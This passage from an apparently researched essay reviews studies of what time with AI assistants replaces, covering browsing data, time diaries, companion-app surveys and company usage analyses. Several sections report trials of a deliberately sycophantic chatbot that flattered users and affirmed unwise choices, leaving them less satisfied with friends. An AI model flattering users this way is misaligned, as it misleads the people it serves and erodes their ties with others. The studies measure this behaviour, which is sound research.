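This is close to functional displacement without displacement of time, so a study that recorded only minutes would miss it. However, Ibrahim and colleagues measured how inclined people were to ask for advice, not whether they asked.

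A shorter experiment suggests how such a change might begin. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to name someone they would normally go to with a problem, then had them discuss the problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make the person they had named understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 SD).

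Friends may have seemed less rewarding compared with the sycophantic chatbot. In the three-week trial, people with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and the smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. As with loneliness and socializing, this analysis can't establish what caused what.

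These results probably overstate the effect of flattery in everyday use. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because affirmation was most likely to matter there. Most conversations with an assistant offer fewer chances to flatter. On the other hand, the experiment lasted only three weeks, and more than half of the people in another of their experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three chatbots.

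The unchanged time with others doesn't contradict the trial in which people gave up AI. Participants in both the sycophantic and neutral chatbot groups had to have twelve conversations, so comparing the groups shows the effect of flattery on social time rather than the effect of using AI. The group with no chatbot is only a limited test of AI's effect, because its members completed only the first and last surveys and could use any AI they liked in between.

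### A fixed half hour of study

An assistant can also change what people do within a task. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. About 70% of the students allowed to use it did so, and almost none of the others did.

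AI left the total time unchanged. Students without it spent 32.6 minutes on the task, and the difference between the groups was 0.2 minutes. But the students who could use AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching:

| Activity | Share of time without AI | Change with access to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, including editing and note-taking | 53.4% | −5.3 points |
| Reading and searching | 44.5% | +4.4 points |
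| Other activities | 2.2% | +0.9 points |

Access to AI had a modest effect on how students spent their time. Based on their own time estimates, it reduced writing by a little under two minutes, and most of that time went to reading and searching.

Most students used nearly all of the 35 minutes, but Contractor and Reyes note that the laboratory offered few other things to do, so this result doesn't show that AI fails to save students time. At home, a student who finishes an essay early can go to bed, meet friends or start on other coursework. The experiment was designed without this choice in order to measure how much students learn in a given time.

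Students who had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards, taken without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later difference was not quite statistically significant. Some students, more of them in the AI group, broke the rules of the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it roughly halves the immediate gain. Still, there is no sign that spending less time writing harmed learning on average.

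The average may hide a difference between ways of using AI. Students who had it write for them lost their advantage within a week, while those who used it to explain things kept more of theirs. Students who only delegated the writing also spent about a third less time reading and searching than students who only used AI for help. But students chose how to use AI, and those who delegated may have been less interested in the topic to begin with. They also made up only about 9% of AI users.

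Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate how they would have scored under the other condition. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have raised their score on the later test by 25.5 points, more than six times the actual effect. Those who had been allowed to use it guessed 3 points, which was close. Simply asking people what an assistant changed can therefore mislead, especially if they have not recently done the same task with and without it.

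### New users and established users

The trials differ in whether they change how much time people spend with AI, and this determines what they can say about displacement.

| Trial | What the researchers varied | Effect on time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | Large, for established users |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Up to about 2 minutes a day |
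| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 10 minutes a day, matched by games |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | None intended |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattery, or no chatbot | None intended between chatbots |
| Contractor and Reyes | AI allowed or forbidden | Within one task of up to 35 minutes |

Even if a trial gave a chatbot to some people and nothing to others, and recorded everything both groups did, it would measure a different effect from a trial that takes AI away from people who already use it.

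A man who asks his colleagues ten questions a week might take two of them to an assistant instead in his first month with it. After two years he might take eight, and no longer have lunch with the colleague who used to answer most of them. His colleagues would then have lost eight questions a week. A trial that gave him the assistant for a month would find a loss of only two. A trial that took it away after two years might find that he asks his colleagues only five more, because the one he used to have lunch with now eats with someone else.

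Trials that give people an assistant and trials that take one away would produce the same answer only if people adjusted at once and could easily go back. This is unlikely for friendships, skills and office routines. Taking an assistant away can also cause problems that people didn't have before they adopted it. Someone who accepted a heavier workload because they had AI to help, for example, would be busier in their first two weeks without it than they were before they started using it.

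People normally open an assistant when they have a question or are bored, but participants in these trials had to talk to a chatbot for a set time, sometimes about a set topic. Guingrich and Graziano recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, as did Ibrahim and colleagues. For many of these participants, ten minutes with a chatbot may have replaced ten minutes of another paid study, which is not what an assistant replaces for most people.

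Participants in such trials have often used AI before. Almost half of the people in the trial by Fang and colleagues already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so for them the trial added a few minutes to an existing habit. People who have never used an assistant are getting harder to find, and those who remain may differ from most people, as the last American households without a television did. Zhao and colleagues expect that researchers will increasingly have to take AI away to study its effects.

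Adding use is the better test if a company wants to know what will happen when it persuades people to talk to its assistant for longer. Taking AI away is better for finding out what people lose through their current use. None of these trials assigned people to use or avoid AI for more than about a month. Longer studies have usually had to do without random assignment, as in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of the companion app Character.AI about a year apart.

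## What can be learned without an experiment?

Records of ordinary life can cover several years and many more people than the trials did, but those people chose whether to use AI. Researchers who rely on such records therefore have to find something that led some people to use AI more than others and has no other connection to how they spent their time.

### Four years of household browsing

Blank and colleagues made a detailed attempt to do this for the home. Their main analysis compares how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 across 42,886 American households that had let the media-measurement company Comscore track their home computers. They counted search, shopping, education and job hunting as productive browsing, and social media, games and films as leisure. They put sites with both uses, such as YouTube, in a third group.

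In a simple comparison, households that had used ChatGPT increased their leisure browsing by a factor of 1.5 and their productive browsing by a factor of 1.7, relative to households that had never used it. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the extra browsing, because something else may have led to both. Someone who loses their job, for example, may try ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend longer on job sites.

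Blank and colleagues therefore built an instrumental variable from what households did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed:

1. A language model listed five main activities for each of about 160,000 websites and judged how many of the five ChatGPT could help with or replace. Facebook scored 0, Google 3 and Wikipedia 5.
2. The researchers calculated how much of each household's browsing time in 2021 went to sites that scored 4 or 5. They call this the household's exposure, and it averaged about 11%.
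3. Among households of similar age and income in the same area, they checked whether the more exposed ones were more likely to take up ChatGPT.
4. They checked whether leisure browsing also grew more in those households, and attributed the extra growth to ChatGPT.

Households one standard deviation higher on the (logged) exposure measure were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. Their leisure browsing also grew by 3.8 log points more. A log point is a hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale, and for small changes it is almost the same as 1%. If all the extra leisure came from the extra 2.5% of households that took up ChatGPT, leisure browsing in those households must have risen by

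$$\frac{3.8}{0.025} \approx 150 \text{ log points}.$$

For changes this large, log points and percentages differ a lot. A rise of 150 log points multiplies a quantity by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, whereas a rise of 150% multiplies it by 2.5.

The table converts the paper's estimates into multiples, where 1 means that browsing changed as much in households with ChatGPT as in those without it.

| Type of site | Simple comparison | With the instrument | 95% confidence interval, with the instrument |
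|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 to 19 |
| Productive | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

The finding that productive browsing stayed the same is only a best guess, because the data are also compatible with a fall of more than half or a near tripling. The evidence that the mix of browsing changed is stronger. The leisure share rose by 31 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 16 to 45.

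### Where the instrument could fail

The instrument is valid only if browsing habits in 2021 affected later growth in leisure browsing solely through ChatGPT. Small violations matter a great deal, because dividing by 0.025 multiplies any bias by 40. If leisure browsing in exposed households would have grown by 1% more than in other households even without ChatGPT, the calculation would turn that 1% into 40 log points.

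Schoolwork is one way this could happen. The sites that scored 4 or 5 include Quizlet, MathXL and Edgenuity, which students use for homework. A household that was highly exposed in 2021 may have had a teenager who studied on the home computer, then left school and was using it for games by 2024. The researchers compared households whose heads were of similar age, but this does not account for the children's ages.

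They did adjust for the broad categories of site each household visited, which should remove much of this problem. Leisure browsing also followed similar trends in more and less exposed households during the year before ChatGPT's release. The gap between them opened mainly in 2024, when many more households were using ChatGPT. These checks make a steady drift unlikely, but they can't rule out a change that happened to come two or three years after 2021.

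The data also miss people who use ChatGPT only on a phone, which makes the estimate too large. If exposure raised adoption by 5 percentage points, and half of the new adopters used ChatGPT only on a phone, the correct estimate would be 75 log points, or roughly a doubling. Exposure may also have led households that would have tried ChatGPT anyway to use it more. The calculation attributes any leisure they gained to the new adopters, which has the same effect on the estimate.

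Other figures also suggest that the estimate is too large. Leisure sites took up less than a fifth of browsing time in 2021, so an average hour of browsing contained at most about 11 minutes of leisure. Multiplying that by 4.5 gives about 50 minutes. ChatGPT accounted for only 2% to 3% of adopters' browsing time at the end of 2024, and that small share would have had to make room for almost 40 more minutes of leisure per hour.

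The estimate for low-income households is even stranger, implying that ChatGPT multiplied their leisure browsing by about 93. The estimates for middle- and high-income households are close to a doubling, and neither is statistically distinguishable from no change. A small increase can produce an enormous ratio when the starting amount is near zero, so households that had barely used their computers for leisure may have strongly influenced the result.

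The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In the half-hour windows around ChatGPT use, productive sites took up 80% of browsing time, compared with 55% for similar households that never used it, so people seem to have used ChatGPT mostly for tasks rather than for fun. Based on the instrument, adoption also appears to have reduced the share of browsing spent on search and raised the share spent on games.

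Because the data leave out what people do offline, a family that started watching films on a laptop instead of on television would also appear to have gained free time.

### From leisure to efficiency

The model that Blank and colleagues used to estimate efficiency starts from what households normally do with extra time online, which they worked out from rainfall. When wet weather raises total browsing, productive browsing rises by about 0.68 log points for each log point of growth in leisure browsing. The 151-point rise in leisure should therefore have come with a rise of about 102 points in productive browsing, but the estimated rise was only 1 point. The model attributes the missing 101 points to ChatGPT making productive tasks more efficient:

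$$(1-\eta)\ln(1+\delta) = 0.68 \times 1.51 - 0.01 \approx 1.01.$$

Here $\delta$ is the gain in efficiency, and $\eta$ describes how households respond to it. If $\eta$ is below 1, they spend less time on a task when it becomes more efficient. The paper's upper figure of 176% comes from raising $e$ to the power 1.01, which gives about 2.75. The lower figure, 76%, assumes that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much. Other values of $\eta$ that the researchers consider possible reduce the gain to about 1%.

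The range of 76% to 176% describes the whole left-hand side of the equation, which the paper calls "scaled" efficiency, not $\delta$ itself, so it isn't comparable with the gain from finishing a 25-minute task in 10. At the researchers' preferred midpoint, $\eta$ is about 0.84, and solving for $\delta$ implies that productive tasks are between about 30 and 500 times as efficient. That can't be right for the average household, which is more evidence that the estimate for leisure is too high.

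### Which websites lost visitors

Other researchers have asked which websites people visit less after they start using chatbots. *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* (Padilla, Lam and colleagues, 2025) draws on browsing records from 2022 and 2023 and reports that online searches fell, but slowly. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the study followed 2,041 people who had begun using a chatbot regularly, and their browsing hardly changed for the first five months. A trial that gave people a chatbot for only a month could have missed the change.

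The slides for *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior* report fewer visits to education sites and the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow, but no drop in visits to Wikipedia, Reddit or social media. Blank and colleagues cite separate research which found that, after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia articles similar to what a chatbot would write lost more views than other articles. Both findings could be right, because some articles can lose readers even if chatbot users visit Wikipedia as a whole about as often as before.

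This pattern mostly fits the principle of functional similarity, since a chatbot can answer a coding question but can't show you a cousin's wedding photographs. However, it is evidence about which websites people visit, not about how they spend their whole day. If every programmer replaced four minutes a day on Stack Overflow with four minutes of asking ChatGPT, the site would lose all its visitors, but programmers would have the same amount of time for everything else.

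Blank and colleagues and Padilla and colleagues also used the same data source, Comscore's panel. So did *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether chatbots displace web browsing or change how people find information. If the panel misses something, such as use on phones, agreement between the studies won't reveal it.

### Longer hours in exposed jobs

Time-use diaries cover the whole day, and their results are less encouraging than those from browsing records. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, compared American diaries from 2022 and 2023, just before and after ChatGPT became available. They ranked occupations by how much generative AI could help with their tasks. Between the two years, people in an occupation at the 75th percentile of the ranking gained 3.75 hours of work a week and lost 3.85 hours of leisure, relative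 to people in one at the 25th percentile. Leisure here includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent on sleep, meals and personal care, so some of the loss may have been sleep.

Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons. When AI makes an hour of work more productive, working another hour pays better. AI can also make it easier for employers to monitor effort. And where workers have little bargaining power, the gains may go to employers or customers instead of allowing shorter hours.

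However, the diaries do not record whether anyone used AI, and few people used it at work that early. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Blank and colleagues found that 12% of employed Americans had used ChatGPT for work by July 2023. Suppose, generously, that use was 25 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation. If only the users worked longer, each must have added 15 hours a week.

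Employers might have raised their expectations of everyone in exposed jobs, whether or not they used AI. But many of these jobs are office jobs, which were still changing after the pandemic. The researchers adjusted for industry-wide and statewide changes, but a change in office work within an industry could still look like an effect of ChatGPT.

Jiang and colleagues also examined diaries from 2004 to 2023, using the similarity between job descriptions and AI patents to measure exposure. An equivalent difference in exposure was associated with 2.25 more hours of work a week, or about half that when they compared each occupation with itself over time. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, including relaxing, socializing and travel, while leisure on screens hardly changed. Time spent on civic activities, such as volunteering, rose slightly. Most of these diaries predate chatbots,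 so the results are only weak evidence of what AI assistants displace.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) cites a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that chatbots had no measurable effect on workers' hours or earnings. The same paper reports that people who used Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office software, spent 31% less time on email, or about 3.6 fewer hours a week, and gained four hours of uninterrupted time for other work. An assistant can change much of what people do in a working week without changing how long they work.

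### Time saved at the desk

Employers may not see what workers do with the time they save. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much workers now produced, with output before AI set at 100. Those who had used AI for work in the past week reported that it had cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. About half of them reported little or no saving.

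Workers who saved more time did not report producing more. The correlation between time saved and reported output was 0.008, where 0 means no relationship. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mainly spent the saved time on leisure at work.

The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Workers had to guess both numbers, and random errors in either would push the correlation towards zero even if time savings did raise output. More than a third of users also said their output had fallen since they began using AI. Some of them may have been struggling with a new tool, as many said they were, but others may have misunderstood the question.

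If Suh and Oh are right, a time diary could easily miss the change. Someone who finishes a report 20 minutes early and reads the news at their desk will probably still record the whole afternoon as work. Hours at work could therefore rise, as Jiang and colleagues found, while the time people actually spend working falls.

### Character.AI users a year later

Browsing records and work surveys don't cover contact with other people. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The paper interprets this as support for social displacement, the idea that chatbots reduce time with people and that losing this time makes users less happy.

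This is a mediation analysis, which is meant to divide the link between two things into the part that passes through a third and the part that doesn't. The link between heavier chatbot use and in-person contact was −0.17 SD, and the link between contact and well-being was about 0.14 SD. Multiplying them gives about −0.02 SD, the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that passes through contact.

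However, the researchers asked about contact only at the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use and well-being. Suppose one user talks to a chatbot every evening and so stops seeing friends. Another moves to a new city, loses touch with friends and then turns to a chatbot for company. A third becomes depressed, avoids people and finds a chatbot easier to talk to. All three would report heavy chatbot use, little contact and low well-being. The multiplication gives the same result for all three, but the chatbot displaced contact only for the first.

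The survey also can't show whether contact fell, because it has no earlier measure to distinguish a user who has always seen few people from one who used to see many. It measured contact with a single question that had six possible answers, the highest being more than three hours a day.

Even if the assumed direction is correct, in-person contact explains only a small part of the relationship between heavier chatbot use and well-being. The part that passed through contact was −0.02 SD, and the remainder was −0.06 SD. These estimates do not fit the abstract's claim that lower in-person contact "mainly explained" the links with well-being. The remainder was not statistically significant, but it was still the larger estimate.

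In their analysis, the researchers replaced current chatbot use with a weighted mix of earlier and current use. The more weight they gave to earlier use, the weaker the mix's link with well-being became. We would expect this if a person's present circumstances affected both their current chatbot use and their well-being, but a short-lived effect of chatbots could produce the same pattern.

Only 37% of the original participants returned, mostly because the others had left the website where the researchers recruited them. Heavier users and happier people were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about people they could not survey.

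### Which comes first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can help establish the order of events. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that there were four surveys, four months apart, and that 979 people completed them all. At any one time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

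People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling less connected. The isolation measure was a single question, and the broader measure was more stable. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

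The most consistent finding is that lonely people turn to chatbots, which is a reason to doubt simple comparisons of users with non-users. The evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is weaker. A marriage that slowly breaks down over a year could increase chatbot use and then isolation, without the first causing the second. Folk and Dunn accounted for major life events such as breakups and moves, but some slow changes don't end in such an event. They also did not measure how much time people spent with others, so we can't tell from their results whether chatbots displaced that time.

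Other studies of this kind disagree about loneliness. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second of three surveys were less lonely at the third. They also became more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. A more demanding model, meant to separate changes within a person from lasting differences between people, did not produce a usable result.

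Researchers have also compared what Replika users wrote on Reddit with posts by similar people. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness and depression. The team interviewed 18 users of AI companions, who often said they had turned to the companions when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. If people start using Replika when their lives are getting worse, their posts might have become sadder even without it.

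To test whether lost contact is the cause, researchers would need to measure chatbot use, contact and loneliness at every survey, and follow people up more than once. They could then check whether a change in a person's use comes before a change in contact, and whether that comes before a change in loneliness. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* does this for the internet, with four surveys of 1,923 older Dutch adults over about ten years. People who used the internet socially more often were later slightly less lonely, but the study found no evidence that more contact was the reason.

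### Bans, outages and age limits

Sometimes access to an assistant changes for reasons unrelated to any one user's life. Access to other technologies has changed this way too, as with South Africa's late introduction of television and the app outages that the court considered in the case against Meta.

In the spring of 2023, Italy's data-protection authority took action against ChatGPT, and OpenAI blocked it there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compares programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that could bypass the block. The study measured output, so it does not show what people did with their time.

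Time diaries might not have detected a change anyway. Suppose that 5% of Italians were using ChatGPT and that losing it gave each of them 10 more minutes of conversation a day. The national average would rise by half a minute. If daily conversation has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, detecting that increase would take about 100,000 diaries with the block and another 100,000 without it.

Outages of an AI assistant come without warning, so they can help researchers learn what people do when it is suddenly unavailable. With phone and computer logs, researchers could check whether users open a search engine, message a colleague or go to a rival assistant, and compare this with the same hours in other weeks. But many users will just wait. A three-hour outage may show what people do when they have to postpone a question, but very little about what they would do without AI for a year. Outages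 can also happen because demand is unusually high, so the comparison hours need to be equally busy.

Character.AI created a more promising comparison in late 2025, when it closed open-ended chat to users under 18. Users aged 17 lost access, while otherwise similar users aged 18 kept it. The change was also meant to last, so the comparison could show effects that take months to appear. Researchers would have to account for teenagers who lied about their age, moved to another app, or soon turned 18. A general survey would include too few affected teenagers, so researchers would need to recruit users directly, ideally before the change.

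None of the time-use studies described above uses any of these events. The best chance to record how people spent their days before the events involving Italy and Character.AI has passed, but there will be more outages to study.

### One day that fits the findings

If the main findings are right, AI gives people more leisure online, lengthens their working day and reduces their contact with others. All three changes can happen to the same person. Here is an invented weekday for an office worker, in minutes.

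| Activity | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | 450 | 480 | +30 |
| Household tasks | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Leisure on the home computer | 20 | 35 | +15 |
| Television | 120 | 105 | −15 |
| Time with friends and family | 60 | 45 | −15 |
| Reading and relaxing alone | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Everything else | 650 | 650 | 0 |

Software on the home computer would record 15 more minutes of leisure and miss the other changes. A diary would show half an hour more work and 20 minutes less leisure. It would also show no change in leisure on screens, because leisure on the computer rose by as much as television time fell. A survey about social life would show 15 fewer minutes with friends and family.

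Each of these changes has a plausible cause. The worker's manager may expect more from someone who has an AI assistant, and the worker may spend some of the extra half hour reading the news at work. Time saved on household tasks tends to come a few minutes at a time, which is enough to play a game but not to visit someone. A longer working day leaves less of the evening for other people. The worker may also have stopped asking colleagues for help, which would reduce contact with them but barely change the figures in the table.

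The findings come from different people in different years, though, so they may not all apply to the same person. Some may also be wrong, and the longer working day is the most doubtful. If it were the main reason people lose contact with others, those who gave up AI should work less and see others more. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI did report more contact, but their working hours didn't clearly change.

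## Which studies could an AI company run?

An AI company records when its users send messages, and it can change the product for some users but not others. Few outside researchers can do either. But the company knows little about what users do with the rest of their day, so it still has to ask them about that to measure what time with the assistant replaces.

The table ranks six kinds of study by how directly they show what people would do if they used the assistant less. The costs and delays are rough estimates.

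| Rank | Study | What it can identify | Cost | Delay | Risk to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paid caps or deactivation, with consent | What people's current use replaces | About $1 million | About a year | Moderate: people lose help they rely on |
| 2 | Delayed feature release | What the use added by one feature replaces | Moderate, mostly for diaries | Months | Low: some people wait longer |
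| 3 | Randomized model behaviour | How one behaviour changes people's time or requests for help | Moderate, mostly for diaries | Months | Low to moderate, depending on the behaviour |
| 4 | Randomized break reminders | Whether reminders reduce use, and what replaces it if use falls enough | Low without diaries, high with them | Weeks to months | Low |
| 5 | Surveys linked to telemetry | How heavy and light users differ | Low | Weeks, or months with a follow-up | Low, mainly to privacy |
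| 6 | Chat-log analysis | What people use the assistant for | Low | Weeks | Low, mainly to privacy |

Most of what companies have published so far comes from the bottom two rows.

### What a chat is about

Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. They removed personal details, separated work interactions from the rest and had Gemini models summarize the conversations. They then grouped similar summaries and matched the non-work groups to activities in the American Time Use Survey.

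More than 86% of conversations had nothing to do with work. Together, the conversations covered activities that fill 98% of Americans' waking hours, but that figure doesn't measure displacement. If a man asks Gemini how long to roast a chicken, his question counts towards food preparation, but he still roasts the chicken. The question replaced looking in a cookbook or calling his mother.

The same problem affects a more striking result, that the share of conversations about government services and civic obligations is almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. Some people who ask about these would otherwise have called an office, and others would have given up.

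Iscenko and colleagues also report that nearly half of medical, legal, financial and government questions come outside nine to five, when offices are usually closed. But about half of a 16-hour waking day falls outside those hours, so questions spread evenly through the day would produce roughly the same result. A question asked at nine in the evening can also replace a telephone call the next morning.

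Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that ATLAS doesn't show whether people saved time. They value the time AI could save American households at about $100 billion, but they assume an average saving of 30 minutes a week. They also replaced the identifiers in the logs so that nobody could trace conversations back to users, which means researchers can't ask those users what else they did that day.

If a company had a model read each conversation and judge what the user would otherwise have done, the results would be unreliable. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the relevant error in Anthropic Insights, a research tool that has Claude answer a researcher's questions about each conversation in a sample. If a question requires a judgment, Claude will make one even when the conversation contains almost no evidence for it. For example,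 when asked about users' attitudes to running, Claude might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running.

Conversations usually don't show what the user would have done instead, so asking that question about them invites guesses. A safer approach is to look only at users who mention the alternative themselves, such as someone who writes that they were about to ring their sister. This avoids guessing, though these users may not be typical.

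METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is studying a narrower question. Anthropic reports that METR had Claude estimate how long coding tasks would have taken without AI, and checked such estimates against known times from an earlier study of developers. The estimates correlated with the known times. This method could help measure how much time an assistant saves, but not what people do with that time.

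A company can also use logs to choose which conversations to study more closely. Anthropic found that, of the conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers and 12% relationships. A company could use these shares to decide whether to ask users about doctors, colleagues or friends.

### Linking answers to use

Surveys can cover some of what the logs leave out. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined surveys and logs to study people who used ChatGPT's voice mode. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional content, such as a user seeking support. They also received 4,076 responses to a short pop-up survey on the ChatGPT website and linked them to users' accounts.

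The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of voice mode on at least one day. Even most power users rarely had emotional conversations, but a few had emotional cues in more than half of theirs. An average over all users could therefore miss a large effect on a small group, which is a good reason for a company to recruit more heavy users than a random sample would include.

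Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 power users over time. Emotional content became more common for a small number of them, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something in the users' lives caused the change. This was partly why they ran a randomized trial with MIT, the four-week ChatGPT trial described earlier. They recruited 2,539 people, and 981 finished. They say they would add a group that used no chatbot if they ran it again.

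Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage records. Users rated their life satisfaction, relationships and self-knowledge, and how capable they felt. Minutes, active days and conversations on Claude.ai had almost no relationship with any of these ratings. The heaviest 1% and 5% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing either, although these groups were small.

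With about 2,000 people, a correlation of 0.06 would usually be detectable, so wellbeing and the amount of use were probably close to unrelated among these users. Claude could still have displaced other activities. Someone could lose an hour a week with friends but gain an hour of rest by finishing work sooner. Sociable people may also use Claude more and lose some contact because of it, but still see more people than light users. The records also leave out time spent with other companies' assistants.

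Wellbeing was more closely related to what Anthropic calls intentional use, which means using AI by choice rather than out of habit and feeling in control of how much one uses it. In March, 86% called their use a deliberate choice, but 38% said they sometimes used AI out of habit. More intentional users gave higher ratings for self-knowledge (a correlation of 0.36), relationships (0.29), capability (0.21) and life satisfaction (0.17).

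Some people give high ratings to everything, which would produce correlations like these. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on a Chinese news site, the correlations with self-knowledge and relationships remained fairly clear after the researchers allowed for this, while the other two weakened. Anthropic suggests that people who feel disconnected from others may open an assistant without thinking when they could have asked a friend, in which case the isolation came before the habit.

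The most direct evidence on displacement comes from interviews with 578 of the users about their relationships. Of these users, 48% said AI had not changed their relationships, 7% had started turning to AI instead of other people for help, and 4% had used AI in place of some emotional exchanges with other people. But 10% used AI to work through feelings or understand other people, and 8% used it to prepare for conversations. Overall ratings of relationships did not change significantly between March and September.

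The 7% is close to the figure in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, where nearly 8% of participants described turning back to other people after giving up AI. Both figures could be too low.

*Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (Faisal, 2026) lists the study's main limits: it was observational, Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using established scales, and only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey.

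It also had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude. Ratings of capability fell by 0.09 points on a five-point scale over the six months, and by 0.27 points among people aged 18 to 24. Anthropic points out that many young people start school or a new job in September, which might make anyone feel less capable. A comparison group of young people would have helped show whether this explained the decline.

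### From a reminder to an experiment

In July 2026 Anthropic added Reflect, a dashboard that shows people when they use Claude and for what. According to Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026), users can also set quiet hours or ask for a nudge to take a break after a certain amount of time. They can dismiss both. ChatGPT also suggests breaks during long sessions, which users can also dismiss.

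People who set quiet hours may already have decided to sleep more, so the company shouldn't simply compare them with people who don't set them. It could instead use an encouragement design, in which it recruits people for a study of their daily habits and invites a random half of them to set quiet hours.

A reminder people can dismiss may hardly change how much they use the assistant, so the study may need a very large sample. Suppose 20% of people accept the invitation and then use the assistant for 5 minutes less a day. Average use then falls by 1 minute a day, and if people spend a fifth of that time socializing, average socializing rises by 12 seconds a day. With an SD of 100 minutes, the earlier sample-size formula gives 3.9 million people per group, each keeping a diary for one day.

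The fall in use itself would be much easier to detect. If daily use has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, about 14,100 people per group are enough, and their telemetry costs almost nothing to collect. A company could therefore learn within weeks that its reminders reduce use, but not what people did instead.

A better trial would invite only people who often use the assistant late at night, let them choose a cut-off time, and make them wait a few minutes before overriding it. Similar limits worked well for phones in *Digital Addiction*. If late-night use fell by 12 minutes on average and people spent half of that time sleeping, detecting the extra 6 minutes of sleep would take about 4,360 one-day diaries per group, assuming sleep also has an SD of 100 minutes.

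The control group could receive a bedtime message that doesn't mention AI, because people might go to bed when reminded of the time, even without a limit.

Anthropic has promised not to use the information in people's reflections for any other purpose. A trial would need new consent and should take its measurements from ordinary usage records that participants agree to share. Axios notes in *Anthropic's Reflection* that even high-level summaries of use can reveal sensitive personal patterns.

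### New features and different behaviour

Companies often release features to some users before others. If the order is random, a company can compare people who have a feature with people still waiting for it. The risk is low because nobody loses anything they had before.

Most features probably add too little use for this method to detect what it replaces. Even the expressive voice in the four-week ChatGPT trial added only about 2 minutes a day compared with text. If a fifth of that time replaced socializing, detecting the loss would take about 980,000 one-day diaries per group. The method is better suited to features that change a large part of someone's day. For an agent that does an hour of someone's paperwork, for example, the main question would be what the person does with the hour saved.

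A company can also randomize how the assistant behaves. When someone asks about a procedure at their own workplace, one version might only answer, and another might also suggest a colleague who may know more. The researchers would ask both groups each week how often they had asked another person for help. Comparing the groups could reveal functional displacement. The study would also improve on the earlier experiments with warm and flattering chatbots, because people would use the assistant when they wanted to, not on a schedule.

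Companies routinely test changes on users, but an experiment on what time with an AI assistant replaces in users' lives needs more than their agreement to the usual terms of service. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about any experiment relating to their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it.

### One trial from consent to publication

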